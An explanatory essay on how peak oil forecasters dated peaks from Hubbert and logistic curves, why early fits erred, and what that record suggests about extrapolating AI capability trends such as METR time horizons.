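# What the record of peak oil forecasting teaches about predicting transformative AI

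## What was peak oil, and why compare it with forecasts of AI?

Peak oil is the year in which oil production, in one region or the whole world, reaches its highest level before declining. The phrase also refers to the view that depletion will soon bring the world's peak. This view owes most to M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, who in 1956 fitted a bell-shaped curve to United States oil output and predicted a peak close to the one that came in 1970. He also predicted that world production would peak around 2000, but that date passed without a lasting decline, as did the dates that later geologists and analysts predicted using his approach. Many forecasters of artificial intelligence now similarly extend a curve of past progress to estimate when AI will transform the economy. Most of their forecasts are too recent to score, but the oil forecasts can already be compared with what happened.

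The worry behind peak oil was that oil could not be produced fast enough, not that it would run out. An economy that burns more than 80 million barrels a day is in trouble if wells can deliver only 60 million, however much oil is still underground. Richard Heinberg, who still argues that the peak will shape the lives of today's young people, writes in Resilience's *Peak Oil for Gen Z* (2026) that the world will never run out completely, because drillers abandon a field once the remaining oil takes too much money and energy to extract.

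### Production, reserves and ultimate recovery

Production is the rate at which oil comes out of the ground, measured in barrels of 159 litres per day or per year. Reserves are the stock of oil in known fields that companies can extract at current prices with current methods, so a higher price or a better drill can add to reserves without anyone finding a new field. Ultimate recovery is all the oil a region will ever produce, so nobody can know it exactly until the last well closes. It includes past production, present reserves, later upward revisions to known fields and the recoverable oil in fields that nobody has yet found.

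*Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, reports that the world had produced 1,128 billion barrels of conventional oil by the end of 2007. Proved reserves, the part that companies and governments report with the most confidence, were about 1,240 billion barrels. Estimates of ultimate recovery ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion. The lowest estimate is smaller than past production and proved reserves combined, so anyone who accepted it had to believe that some of the reported reserves did not exist or did not count as conventional. Some analysts did believe that reported reserves were overstated. In the 1980s, several members of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, abruptly raised their stated reserves with little or no exploratory drilling. The United Arab Emirates raised its figure by 195% in 1986.

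Companies add to oil reserves as they draw them down, so dividing reserves by annual production does not show how many years of oil are left. On the 2007 figures, the division gives 42 years. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* applies the same division to BP's figures from 1980 to 2016, and the result grows by about half a year each year, even though production was rising too.

Conventional oil is, roughly, oil that flows from ordinary wells, but analysts define it differently. Sorrell and colleagues classify oil mainly by the type of liquid. They count crude oil and the light liquids that come up with natural gas, and leave out sources such as the Canadian oil sands. The International Energy Agency (IEA) classifies oil by the rock it comes from. In the IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates*, conventional oil comes from rock porous enough for it to flow freely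 to the well, and "tight oil", which drillers free from shale by fracturing the rock, is unconventional. By that definition, the conventional share of world output fell from 97% in 2000 to 77% in 2024. The IEA therefore excludes the American shale boom from conventional oil, but Sorrell and colleagues' 2009 definition would seem to include much of it, since tight oil is chemically crude oil. A forecast that "conventional oil" will peak by some year can be right or wrong depending on which definition the forecaster used.

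### Why every field declines

Oil sits under pressure in the pores of rock. Expanding gas and encroaching water push it towards the well. As oil leaves, the pressure drops and a growing share of what reaches the surface is water. The IEA studied the records of about 15,000 oil and gas fields and found that output from conventional oil fields falls by an average of 5.6% a year after the peak. The largest fields lose 2.7% a year and small ones more than 11%. Output falls at these rates even though operators spend money to slow the decline. The agency estimates that world oil production would fall by about 8% a year over the next decade if all investment in existing sources stopped. Around 80% of the oil produced in 2024 came from fields past their peak.

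An oil field's output is certain to decline eventually, but it is hard to know when the decline will start. Output from the Takula field off Angola peaked in 1987 at 120,000 barrels a day, then fell. In the early 1990s the operator started pumping in water to restore the pressure, and output soon climbed to a new peak of 170,000. An analyst who declared in 1988 that the field had peaked would have understood the physics of its decline but dated the peak too early.

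A region's oil production can peak while companies are still finding oil there. Most of a region's oil lies in a few very large fields, which explorers tend to find early, partly because large fields cover more ground. In a toy model by Sorrell and colleagues, one new field starts producing each year, each 10% smaller than the last, and every field's output rises and then declines. The region's total output starts to fall when the small new fields no longer make up for the declines at the big old ones, which under these assumptions happens when about a third of the recoverable oil is gone. Analysts may not be able to foresee the peak from reserve figures, because reserves are still large and discoveries continue. Production in the British part of the North Sea peaked in 1999, which surprised many analysts even though Britain is one of the few countries that publish accurate figures for each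 field.

### Three claims under one name

People used "peak oil" for three claims that need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that world oil output must some day peak. Hardly anyone disputed it. Sorrell and colleagues wrote in 2009 that both camps accepted that conventional oil would peak and disagreed mainly about when. The claim follows from oil being finite, because production that starts at zero and must end near zero has a maximum somewhere in between. It is also nearly impossible to refute, especially because Resilience's definition includes a peak caused by falling demand, such as from a switch to electric cars.

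A dated forecast is a much stronger claim. To name a year, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much oil will ever be recovered, a rule for how production changes as the oil is used up, and an assumption, often unstated, about prices and technology. In 2009 most pessimists put the peak before 2020, and several thought it had already happened. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes had picked Thanksgiving Day 2005. The optimists, including the IEA, expected no peak before 2030. The real dispute was over when the peak would come, and that is the dispute the record of failed dates bears on.

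Some forecasters also predicted collapse. A peak would cause collapse only if output fell steeply afterwards and substitutes arrived too slowly, and the pessimists had an argument for both. Sorrell and colleagues calculated that the industry had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity every year just to keep output level. They also cite an estimate that a crash programme in the Canadian oil sands could deliver only 5 million barrels a day by 2030, less than 6% of projected world output. Optimists answered that rising prices would pay for new discoveries, better recovery from old fields and sources that were harder to exploit. Some predictions went well beyond economics. Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar and scathing critic of the movement, collects a few in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking*. The geologist L.F. Ivanhoe wrote of "the inevitable doomsday",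 and Richard Duncan, an engineer, expected humanity to return to hunting and gathering.

Separating these claims changes what the failed forecasts show. A missed date does not refute the claim that output must peak eventually, or the prediction of collapse, which was conditional on a peak that did not come on schedule. It does remove the urgency, which was most of the movement's appeal. Even Smil, a critic of the movement, objected to the dates and the predictions of collapse. In 2006 he likened the preoccupation with an imminent peak to an apocalyptic cult, but in the same piece he predicted that conventional oil would become a less important part of the world's energy supply.

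### The AI terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its arrival is hard to date, so forecasters use several narrower milestones instead. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will be reached, and takeoff is the course and speed of progress once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Forecasters often extrapolate a measure called the time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best public models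 in late 2026 can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they still fall short of people on work that depends on judgment.

### Why compare them

The most obvious similarity is that both kinds of forecast extend a past trend, in annual oil output for Hubbert's successors and in time horizons for AI forecasters. Faisal gives the latest doubling time for AI time horizons as roughly 3.6 months. The oil series at least has a fixed unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps along a straight line on the usual chart may therefore differ in difficulty.

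Another similarity is that world oil output has only one all-time peak and transformative AI will arrive only once, if at all, so forecasters cannot build a track record on either event. Oil forecasters could at least practise on individual countries and oil fields, many of which had already peaked. AI forecasters have to practise on milestones, and it is an open question how much they can learn from them about transformative AI.

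In both cases, the fiercest arguments are also about causes that the curve leaves out. Hubbert's equation includes neither oil prices nor drilling technology. Pessimists thought geology would matter most anyway, while optimists thought investment would. The matching argument in AI is about which abilities the measured tasks represent. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that training has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but that it is unclear how far those gains carry over to work such as choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Another missing cause could make progress faster than the curve predicts. The same article mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may already be doubling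 the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading developer. A curve fitted to years when people did nearly all the research does not account for this effect.

Peak oil and AI forecasting both have committed communities. Colin Campbell, a petroleum geologist who predicted several dates for the peak, founded an association for the study of peak oil in 2000. Heinberg's article first appeared in 2025 and Resilience republished it in August 2026, so the movement has continued after many of its predicted dates passed. In AI, the people who forecast progress overlap with those who measure it. For example, Ajeya Cotra, a well-known forecaster, now works at METR. Such communities gather data and develop arguments that outsiders would not bother with, but they also give their members a reason to keep believing.

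Peak oil forecasters predicted that growth would end, while many AI forecasters predict that it will continue, so the lesson of the comparison is less obvious than it looks. People have drawn it both ways. *Lessons From Peak Oil* (2025), a blog post, counts worries about existential risk from AI among the "doomer" scenarios that the failure of peak oil should make us doubt. Yet the first reason it gives for that failure is that the forecasters underestimated technological innovation. Applied to AI, that is a reason to expect stronger systems sooner, which many people worried about existential risk already fear.

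*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against people who expect AI progress to follow an S-curve and level off in time. One of its examples is the United Nations' birthrate projections for countries where births are falling, which repeatedly showed the decline levelling off while actual birthrates kept falling. On this reading, people who say AI progress is about to stall resemble the peak oil forecasters. But the essay also grants that some curves do level off. For example, a speed record has stood since ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

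Underestimating growth can lead forecasters to predict peak oil too early but transformative AI too late. The peak oil forecasters underestimated oil output, and Cotra made the same mistake with AI capability. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend. By March METR had put one model at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra called her forecast much too conservative.

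## How did forecasters get a peak date from a curve?

Peak oil forecasters who used curves worked in one of two ways, and Hubbert devised both. In 1956 he took an estimate of how much oil the United States would ever produce and drew a production curve to match it. By 1962 he had stopped trusting such estimates and was using the industry's records to work out both the total and the date. Records from before a peak contain very little information about the total, but the second method looks more objective because nobody has to guess how much oil is left, and many later forecasters copied it.

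### The hand-drawn curve of 1956

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from the facts that production of any finite resource begins at zero and must end at zero, and that the area under a graph of yearly production equals the total amount ever produced. An estimate of that total, called ultimate recovery, therefore fixes the area under the curve but not its shape.

Hubbert based his estimate on other people's figures. Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, had estimated that American land would yield 110 billion barrels with the production methods of about 1948. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery had improved since then. Government geologists' figures for the seabed came to 17 billion, which he rounded up to 20 billion, bringing the total to 150 billion. As a check, he took another geologist's estimate of 170 billion barrels for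 all liquid hydrocarbons, subtracted the share that was not crude oil, and got 144 billion.

Hubbert then drew the curve on a grid. Each rectangle was 25 years wide and 1 billion barrels a year high, so it represented 25 billion barrels, and the area under a curve for 150 billion barrels had to equal six rectangles. Americans had already produced about 52 billion barrels, which filled about two. Output was about 2.4 billion barrels a year and still rising, so the peak had to lie ahead. But the remaining four rectangles also had to include a long decline, because old fields run down slowly. Hubbert found that these constraints left him little room to vary the curve, which peaked in about 1965.

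He then supposed that his estimate was 50 billion barrels too low, an error equal to eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field. The curve for 200 billion peaked around 1970, which turned out to be right. So the famous correct forecast came from the case that Hubbert included to allow for error, and his best estimate was about five years early. Accounts differ on where the extra 50 billion came from. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest* describes it as an arbitrary addition to allow for better technology. In *Techniques of Prediction as Applied to the Production of Oil and Gas* (1982), a symposium paper from the US standards agency now called NIST, Hubbert recalled that 150 to 200 billion had been the industry's consensus.

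Adding a third more oil had moved the peak by only five years. Hubbert considered this the great strength of the method, and in the NIST paper he calculated that even 300 billion barrels would have delayed the peak only to about 1978. Production was growing so fast that even a huge addition would not last long. Americans had taken 80 years to produce the first half of their oil to date and 16 years to produce the second half. Because the date depends so little on the total, a correct date is weak evidence for the estimate of the total behind it. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) puts American output up to 2021 at 239 billion barrels, which is well above both of Hubbert's totals, although it includes Alaska and his did not.

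To date the world peak, Hubbert also had to assume its height. He put ultimate recovery at 1,250 billion barrels, but people had used only about 7% of the world's oil and gas by then, so the rest of the curve could take many shapes. He assumed that output would peak at two and a half times its level at the time, which placed the peak at about 2000. A higher peak would have come sooner. Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011) reports that Hubbert revised the forecast in 1969. His more optimistic case raised ultimate recovery to 2,100 billion barrels but still peaked in 2000, because he had also tripled the peak's height from 12.5 billion to 37.5 billion barrels a year.

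Hubbert knew that his method did not require a single peak. Oil output in Illinois peaked around 1910 and again, much higher, in 1940, after explorers began using the seismograph to map rock hidden under glacial debris. Hubbert counted the squares left under the Illinois curve and concluded that a third wave was due. It came in the decade after 1953, when operators flooded old fields with water. Deming argues that if a production curve can have several peaks, a forecast that assumes one peak has little or no predictive value. Hubbert's answer was that a large country's output is the sum of thousands of fields, whose irregularities cancel out. That holds if the irregularities are unrelated, but not when a new technique raises output in many fields at once, as the seismograph did in Illinois.

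Hubbert did not use the logistic S-curve until later, though people often describe his 1956 curves as logistic. Richard Duncan's *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) points out that the 1956 curves are lopsided, whereas logistic production curves are symmetrical about the peak. Duncan agreed with critics that the symmetrical bell curve is no good for real forecasts, but he defended the older method as a way to combine everything a forecaster knows about a country's geology, technology and politics. The older method is hard to test, because two forecasters with the same data can draw different curves.

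### Getting the total from the records

Hubbert's 1956 forecast depended on agreement about how much oil would ultimately be recovered, but the forecast itself soon undermined that agreement. After he showed that 150 to 200 billion barrels meant a peak within 10 to 15 years, published estimates rose to 250, 300, 400 and finally 590 billion. By his account in the NIST paper, this took about five years and involved almost no new information. Hubbert was a party to the dispute, so his view of other people's motives calls for some caution. Still, his method could tolerate an error of a third in ultimate recovery but not a fourfold one. When he wrote a report on energy for the National Academy of Sciences in 1962, the lowest estimates implied a peak in about 1965 and the highest implied one close to 2000.

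Hubbert therefore set aside estimates of ultimate recovery and used discoveries to date the peak. He counted cumulative discoveries as all the oil produced so far plus proved reserves. Companies have to find oil before they can pump it, so discoveries run ahead of production, and in the United States the gap had been about ten and a half years since 1925. The rate of discovery seemed to have peaked around 1957. Adding the gap to that date put the production peak in the late 1960s.

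He tried several equations on the discovery record to get more exact figures, and only the logistic curve fitted well. It gave an ultimate recovery of 170 billion barrels and a production peak in mid-1967.

### The logistic curve

Let Q be all the oil produced so far, P the production per year and U the ultimate recovery. The logistic curve follows from one assumption:

P = bQ(1 − Q/U)

At first Q is tiny compared with U, so the bracket is close to 1 and yearly production is about b times Q. Because production adds to Q, both grow exponentially at the rate b, which is 7% a year if b is 0.07. The bracket is the share of the oil not yet produced, so it shrinks as production continues. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* treats Q as a rough measure of the size of the oil economy, including its equipment and customers, which pushes production up. It treats the bracket as representing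 the growing difficulty of extracting what remains.

On a graph of P against Q, the equation is a parabola that starts at zero and returns to zero at Q = U. Its slope, b − 2bQ/U, is zero when Q = U/2, so production peaks when exactly half of the oil is gone, at a rate of bU/4. On a graph against time, Q follows an S-curve and P follows a symmetrical bell curve.

Solving the equation gives the date. Call the ratio of remaining oil to produced oil N, so that N = (U − Q)/Q. In a logistic process N shrinks by the same proportion every year, and at the peak it equals 1. That gives

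years to the peak = ln(N)/b

where ln is the natural logarithm. In Hubbert's 1962 fit to discoveries, N was 46.8 at the start of 1901 and b was 0.0687. The formula gives 56 years, which is how he dated the peak in discoveries to 1957. The logarithm also explains why extra oil buys so little time. If b is 0.07 and Q is still small, doubling U delays the peak by only about ten years.

To find b and U from production figures, divide the first equation by Q:

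P/Q = b − (b/U)Q

This is the equation of a straight line. A forecaster plots P/Q against Q for each year, draws a straight line through the points, and reads b where the line meets the vertical axis and U where it meets the horizontal axis.

In the NIST paper, Hubbert derived the parabola from a mathematical simplification rather than from geology. He wrote P as a sum of powers of Q and kept the fewest terms that would let production start and end at zero. He called the result an idealization and said that real curves need not follow it. He was scathing about blind extrapolation, and his cautionary example was American pig iron, whose output grew by 6.9% a year for 60 years until growth dropped to 1.8% within about three years. Hubbert thought that oil forecasters could do better because they understood the mechanism, the steady depletion of a fixed stock. But a fixed stock only guarantees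 that production is zero at both ends. It does not determine the path in between, which sets the date of the peak.

### A worked example

If b is 0.07 and U is 200 billion barrels, P/Q is 0.0525 when Q is 50 billion. About seven years later, Q is 70 billion and P/Q is 0.0455. The line through these two points falls by 0.007 for every 20 billion barrels. A forecaster who extends the line in both directions can read b as its value at Q = 0, which is 0.07, and U as the value of Q where the line reaches zero, which is 200 billion. At the second reading N is 130/70, so the formula gives a peak about 9 years later.

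If the second reading is 5% too high, perhaps because of an unusually good year, the line falls less steeply. The forecaster has to extend it far past the last point, so a small change in slope moves the far end a lot. The estimate of ultimate recovery becomes about 272 billion barrels, and the predicted peak is about 16 years away.

| Error in the second reading | P/Q at Q = 70 | Ultimate recovery (billion barrels) | Years to the peak |
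|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 0.0432 | 163 | 4 |
| None | 0.0455 | 200 | 9 |
| 5% too high | 0.0478 | 272 | 16 |
| 10% too high | 0.0501 | 479 | 30 |

If the reading is a little over 15% too high, the line is flat and there is no peak at all.

Real forecasters have dozens of points, so random errors partly cancel. But high prices or a new drilling technique can raise output for a decade, and the resulting error doesn't cancel because it tilts the whole recent part of the line. Forecasters rely on that part because P and Q are both small in the early years, which makes their ratio jump about. When Hubbert used this method on discoveries up to 1980, the points formed a good straight line only from 1955 onwards.

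The fitting technique matters too. Hubbert and Jean Laherrère, another peak oil forecaster, used equivalent equations but got different curves because they found the constants in different ways, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Understanding Hubbert curve*. In *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, the straight-line method gives an ultimate recovery of 1,740 billion barrels on world data up to 2016, while fitting the S-curve directly gives about 1,922 billion.

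### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Logistic curves often fit production data closely, which makes them persuasive. Alfred Cavallo, a physicist and energy consultant, tested how much a close fit is worth in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). He rebuilt the American production record that Hubbert had in 1962 and found the best-fitting logistic curve for each of a series of assumed values of ultimate recovery, from 150 to 600 billion barrels. He scored the fits by r², on which 1 is a perfect match. The curves scored 0.9991 for 150 billion barrels, 0.9987 for Hubbert's 170 billion, and 0.9946 for 600 billion.

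Cavallo concluded that the fit gave no reason to prefer any of these totals, though a total of 150 billion barrels put the peak in 1964 and 350 billion put it in 1982.

All the scores are high because cumulative production can only rise. Almost any smooth rising curve will account for most of the variation in such a series, and the logistic has three constants that can be adjusted to fit it. The curves differ mainly in future years.

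The best-fitting total was also the easiest for Cavallo to reject. In 1962 American wells produced 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced another 3.6 million, but regulators limited output to match demand and keep prices up. An industry with that much spare capacity was not going to peak within two years for lack of oil. Cavallo knew this from the industry's history and could not have learned it from the curve. Because regulators limited output, the production record that Hubbert extrapolated partly reflected their decisions.

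The same problem appears on a larger scale when *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* fits a curve directly to world data. The curve's typical error is only about 20 billion barrels. It puts the world peak in 2001 and the total that will ever be produced at 1,922 billion barrels. But by 2016 the world had produced 1,423 billion barrels and had proved reserves of another 1,707 billion. About 70% of those reserves would have to be fictitious for the fitted total to be right.

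### What early data leave open

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data can determine it. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues argue that the ceiling of an S-curve is usually not identifiable, or only barely, from data that stop before the inflection point, which for cumulative oil production is the peak year. Their argument applies equally to epidemics, the spread of new products and the S-curves that people now fit to AI progress.

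Forecasters treat every S-curve as the product of growth and a brake. Growth operates from the start, so early data measure it well. The brake has little effect until the quantity reaches a sizeable fraction of its ceiling. In the logistic equation the brake is 1 − Q/U, where Q is the amount extracted so far and U is the ceiling. When a tenth of the oil is gone, the brake has reduced the growth rate by only a tenth, and the forecaster has to find that small effect in noisy figures. After the curve turns, new data help estimate the ceiling but add little information about the original growth rate.

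All of this assumes that the forecaster knows how growth slows as it approaches the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also construct curves that grow exponentially until they are halfway to the ceiling and only then begin to slow. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest one reaches its halfway point, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements before then could not tell them apart. Fitting a logistic curve to those measurements gives no ceiling, because the line of P/Q against Q is flat while growth is exponential. With noisy measurements the fit may produce a ceiling, but it will come from the noise and the choice of equation.

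Real processes can behave similarly. The paper simulates an infection in a population where 10% of people differ from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Two versions with quite different settings produce the same number of cases for 18 days and then diverge sharply. The oil equivalent would be rock that companies cannot yet exploit. Output from ordinary wells contains no information about how much oil fracturing will one day free from shale.

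Early fits are also wrong in a consistent direction, which matters more for the history of peak oil than their uncertainty does. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an outbreak person by person and fitted a logistic curve to the case count at successive moments. Before the real turn, the fitted turn kept moving later, staying close to the date of the forecast. The fitted ceiling was unstable too, and they report that early estimates of a ceiling generally drift towards twice the current level. The two errors are linked because a logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, so a fit that places the turn at the present must place the ceiling at twice the present level.

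A forecaster who refits the curve every year will therefore tend to find each time that the peak is near. Epidemic forecasters had the same experience. A July 2020 paper that relied on logistic curves predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

The simplest remedy in the paper is to stop forecasting from fitted S-curves. The paper acknowledges that businesses and governments cannot always wait for better evidence, so it also suggests using knowledge from outside the data, such as the growth rate, the ceiling, or whether the curve is symmetrical.

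To show the value of knowing the growth rate, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. This test probably makes the method look better than it is. The procedure began by treating all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average estimate was already 1, the correct value, before it used any data. The typical noise was larger than the true value of each of the first three readings, so the data cannot have contributed much. The estimates also varied more from trial to trial when the growth rate was known.

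A more useful suggestion is to treat the ceiling from an early fit as a lower bound, or to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling. The oil fits support this, since Hubbert's 170 billion barrels for the United States and the 1,922 billion for the world are both best read as minimums. The rule helps much less with dates, because it implies only that the peak may not have happened yet.

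### When a fit deserves more trust

Defenders of curve fitting accept some of this, but they reply that fits become reliable once the curve has turned, and that a forecaster who knows the ceiling from another source does not need to infer it from the data. Hubbert went further, claiming in the NIST paper that after about a third of the cycle, production data were enough to find the constants with reasonable accuracy.

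Hubbert's own 1962 forecast is a better argument for waiting until after the turn. Cavallo refitted the production record, which by Hubbert's equation had reached only about 41% of its ceiling. But Hubbert had first fitted the discovery record, which had reached about 58% and was already past the turn. He then had to extrapolate only about six years to the production peak, and he missed the actual date by about three years.

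The estimated ceiling also changed little as new data came in. Hubbert got 170 billion barrels again in 1972, and between 162 and 165 billion with data up to 1980. He also checked the total using the amount of oil found per foot of exploratory drilling, which he thought prices could hardly affect. In theory, this yield falls in proportion to the oil still undiscovered, so a forecaster can estimate the total by extending the decline to zero.

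Yet a steady estimate can be wrong, as the 239 billion barrels produced by 2021 suggest. Hubbert's discovery figures counted only oil that companies had proved and could recover with the equipment they had installed. Refitting the curve every few years could confirm how much of that oil there was, but it could not reveal oil that was out of reach at the time. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar point mathematically, with S-curves that are identical up to and including the turn and then level off at different ceilings. Even after the turn, a forecaster can infer the ceiling only with good reason to think that the curve is symmetrical.

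*An Experiment to Evaluate Methods for Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources* (Sterman and Richardson, 1985) reports the most favourable test of Hubbert's method. Nobody will know for decades how much oil the world will ultimately recover, so Sterman and Richardson built a computer model of the world oil industry and set the amount themselves. The model started with just over 5,000 billion barrels in the ground, of which companies could eventually recover at most about 3,000 billion. They then applied Hubbert's method to the model's records. The method could estimate the recoverable total accurately as early as twenty years before the simulated world peak, while a rival method based on comparing geological regions gave totals that were too high.

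This is evidence for Hubbert's method, because the simulated industry responds to prices and improves its technology, and his equation leaves both out. But technology in the model improves gradually, with diminishing returns and a fixed limit on recoverable oil, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work after an abrupt change such as the arrival of the seismograph in Illinois.

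An estimate of the ceiling, U, made independently of the curve also depends on the drilling record, and on what prices and technology have made worth drilling. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, but oil has no such obvious limit, and Hubbert gave the best argument that geology does not supply one. In the NIST paper, he broke recoverable oil down into the volume of sediment, the share of it that can hold oil, the pore space, the fraction of the pore space that contains oil, and the fraction of that oil that wells can extract. Geologists know most of these fairly well. But the fraction of the pore space that contains oil is about 2% in the Los Angeles basin and about 0.02% across the lower 48 states, and only drilling can show which figure is closer for a new region.

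*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) is a recent defence of curve fitting. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who regards the logistic curve as a law of natural growth, fitted it to about a century of monthly American oil data ending in 2018. The fit is excellent for oil from traditional wells. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the midpoint falls in June 1976, give or take three months. The margin on the ceiling is only 2.8% either way. Both margins are narrow, as one would hope with data that run decades past the midpoint.

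Modis got them, though, only by removing the oil that companies produced by fracturing shale. Total American output followed a single logistic curve closely until about 2008, when that curve was 80% complete, and then rose far above it. A forecaster in 2008 would have had a superb fit, with the turn three decades in the past, and would still have been wrong about how much oil the country would produce. Modis calls shale oil a "mutation" and gives it its own S-curve. This describes what happened reasonably well, but nobody could have used it to forecast total output before the mutation appeared.

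The shale curve was only 30% complete in 2018, and its margins of error are much wider, at plus or minus 30% for the ceiling and plus or minus a year and a half for the midpoint, which it puts in February 2021. These margins come from a simulation study of logistic fits, so they allow for noise around an S-curve but not for growth that follows some other path. Sandberg and colleagues would expect an early fit to put the midpoint close to the present, and this one was less than three years after the data ended. Modis added the two curves together and projected that total output would fall from 4.26 billion barrels in 2018 to 4.06 billion in 2020 and 2.9 billion in 2025. By Deming's figures, output rose to 4.5 billion in 2019.

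## How accurate were the forecasts?

American oil output in 2025 was about 5 billion barrels, far more than Modis projected. Most peak oil forecasts are harder to score because they contain several predictions: the year of the peak, its height, how output would fall afterwards, and often what would happen to prices and the economy. Hubbert is famous for getting the year right for the United States, but he did much worse on the height of the peak and the decline. Some forecasters who dated the world peak too early did foresee expensive oil, unlike their optimistic critics.

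### The United States

American oil output peaked at 3.5 billion barrels in 1970, the year Hubbert had forecast in his higher case. Smil calculated in IEEE Spectrum that this was nearly 20% more than Hubbert's curve showed. By 2000, output was 2.3 times Hubbert's figure. His estimate left out Alaska, which produced about a sixth of that year's oil, but even without Alaska, output was nearly twice his figure.

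Output did fall for a long time, apart from a partial recovery when Alaskan oil arrived in the late 1970s. Deming gives 1.8 billion barrels for 2008, about half of the 1970 peak. Then companies began producing oil from shale on a large scale. American output passed the 1970 record in 2018, and in 2019 it was more than six times the figure on Hubbert's higher curve and 13 times the figure on his lower curve. Output reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, according to *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. That is more than 40% above the 1970 level, and the agency expects 13.8 million in 2026.

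Deming concludes that the shale boom falsified Hubbert's theory. Hubbert's defenders can reply that he was forecasting oil from ordinary wells, and Modis's logistic fit to that oil does put its midpoint in the 1970s. This defends his date for the peak but not the rest of his forecast, because output was already far above his curve in 2000, years before shale added much to it.

Hubbert's 1970 date was also less remarkable than its fame suggests, because earlier forecasters had reached similar dates. Adam Brandt, then at the University of California, Berkeley, collected their forecasts in a review of oil depletion models for the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC 2009). In 1953, Eugene Ayres predicted that American production would peak in 1960 if ultimate recovery was 100 billion barrels and in 1970 if it was 200 billion. Three years later, Hubbert's higher case used the same total and gave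 the same year. Analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a graph with a peak in 1970 one month before Hubbert presented his paper, and he cited their work. A presidential commission had predicted a peak between 1963 and 1967. Anyone who combined the usual estimates of ultimate recovery with the usual growth rates was likely to get a date within a few years of 1970.

These forecasters also shared Hubbert's main error, which was to underestimate how much oil the United States would ultimately recover. According to Resilience's *A summary of Adam Brandt’s “Review of Mathematical Models of Future Oil Supply”*, all the 1950s studies in the review made this error, some of them by a lot, even though their predicted peak dates were reasonable.

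Earlier forecasts of a decline in American oil production were wrong, and few people remember them. Two geologists said in 1883 that the oil would run out within a generation. In 1909 another calculated that it would last 90 years at the current rate of production but only 25 if production kept growing, which implies growth of about 9% a year. In 1920 David White, of the US Geological Survey, expected production to peak within five years and possibly within three, but it grew about eightfold by 1970. Counting only Hubbert's forecast makes predictions of an American peak look much more reliable than they were.

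Hubbert's 1956 paper also forecast American natural gas production, with results similar to those for oil. He put ultimate recovery at 850 trillion cubic feet and expected production to peak in about 1970 at roughly 14 trillion a year. Production peaked only three years later, in 1973, but at about 22 trillion, so his figure for the peak was more than a third too low. Output fell to about 16 trillion by 1986, then recovered, passed the 1973 record in 2011 and exceeded 37 trillion in 2023.

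### The world

The world forecasts rarely got even the date right. In the most influential one, "The End of Cheap Oil" (*Scientific American*, 1998), Campbell and Laherrère expected conventional oil to peak before 2010. Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, argued in his 2005 book *Twilight in the Desert* that Saudi Arabia was at or near its peak, which would have made a world peak hard to avoid. The Energy Watch Group, a German network of scientists and politicians, announced in 2007 that world oil production had peaked in 2006. Sorrell and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2009 and gave a range of dates instead of a single year.

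Most of the recent figures in the table come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*, an annual compilation that BP used to publish.

| Forecaster | Date made | Predicted peak | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert | 1956 | World crude oil in about 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year | Output in 2000 was about 25 billion barrels and still rising |
| Campbell and Laherrère | 1998 | Conventional oil, before 2010 | Total output kept rising; conventional crude, narrowly defined, peaked in 2008 |
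| Deffeyes | 2004–05 | World oil on 24 November 2005 | Output was 14% higher in 2018 than in 2005 |
| Simmons | 2005 | Saudi oil, at once or soon | Saudi crude output rose from about 9.6 million barrels a day in 2005 to 10.7 million in 2016 |
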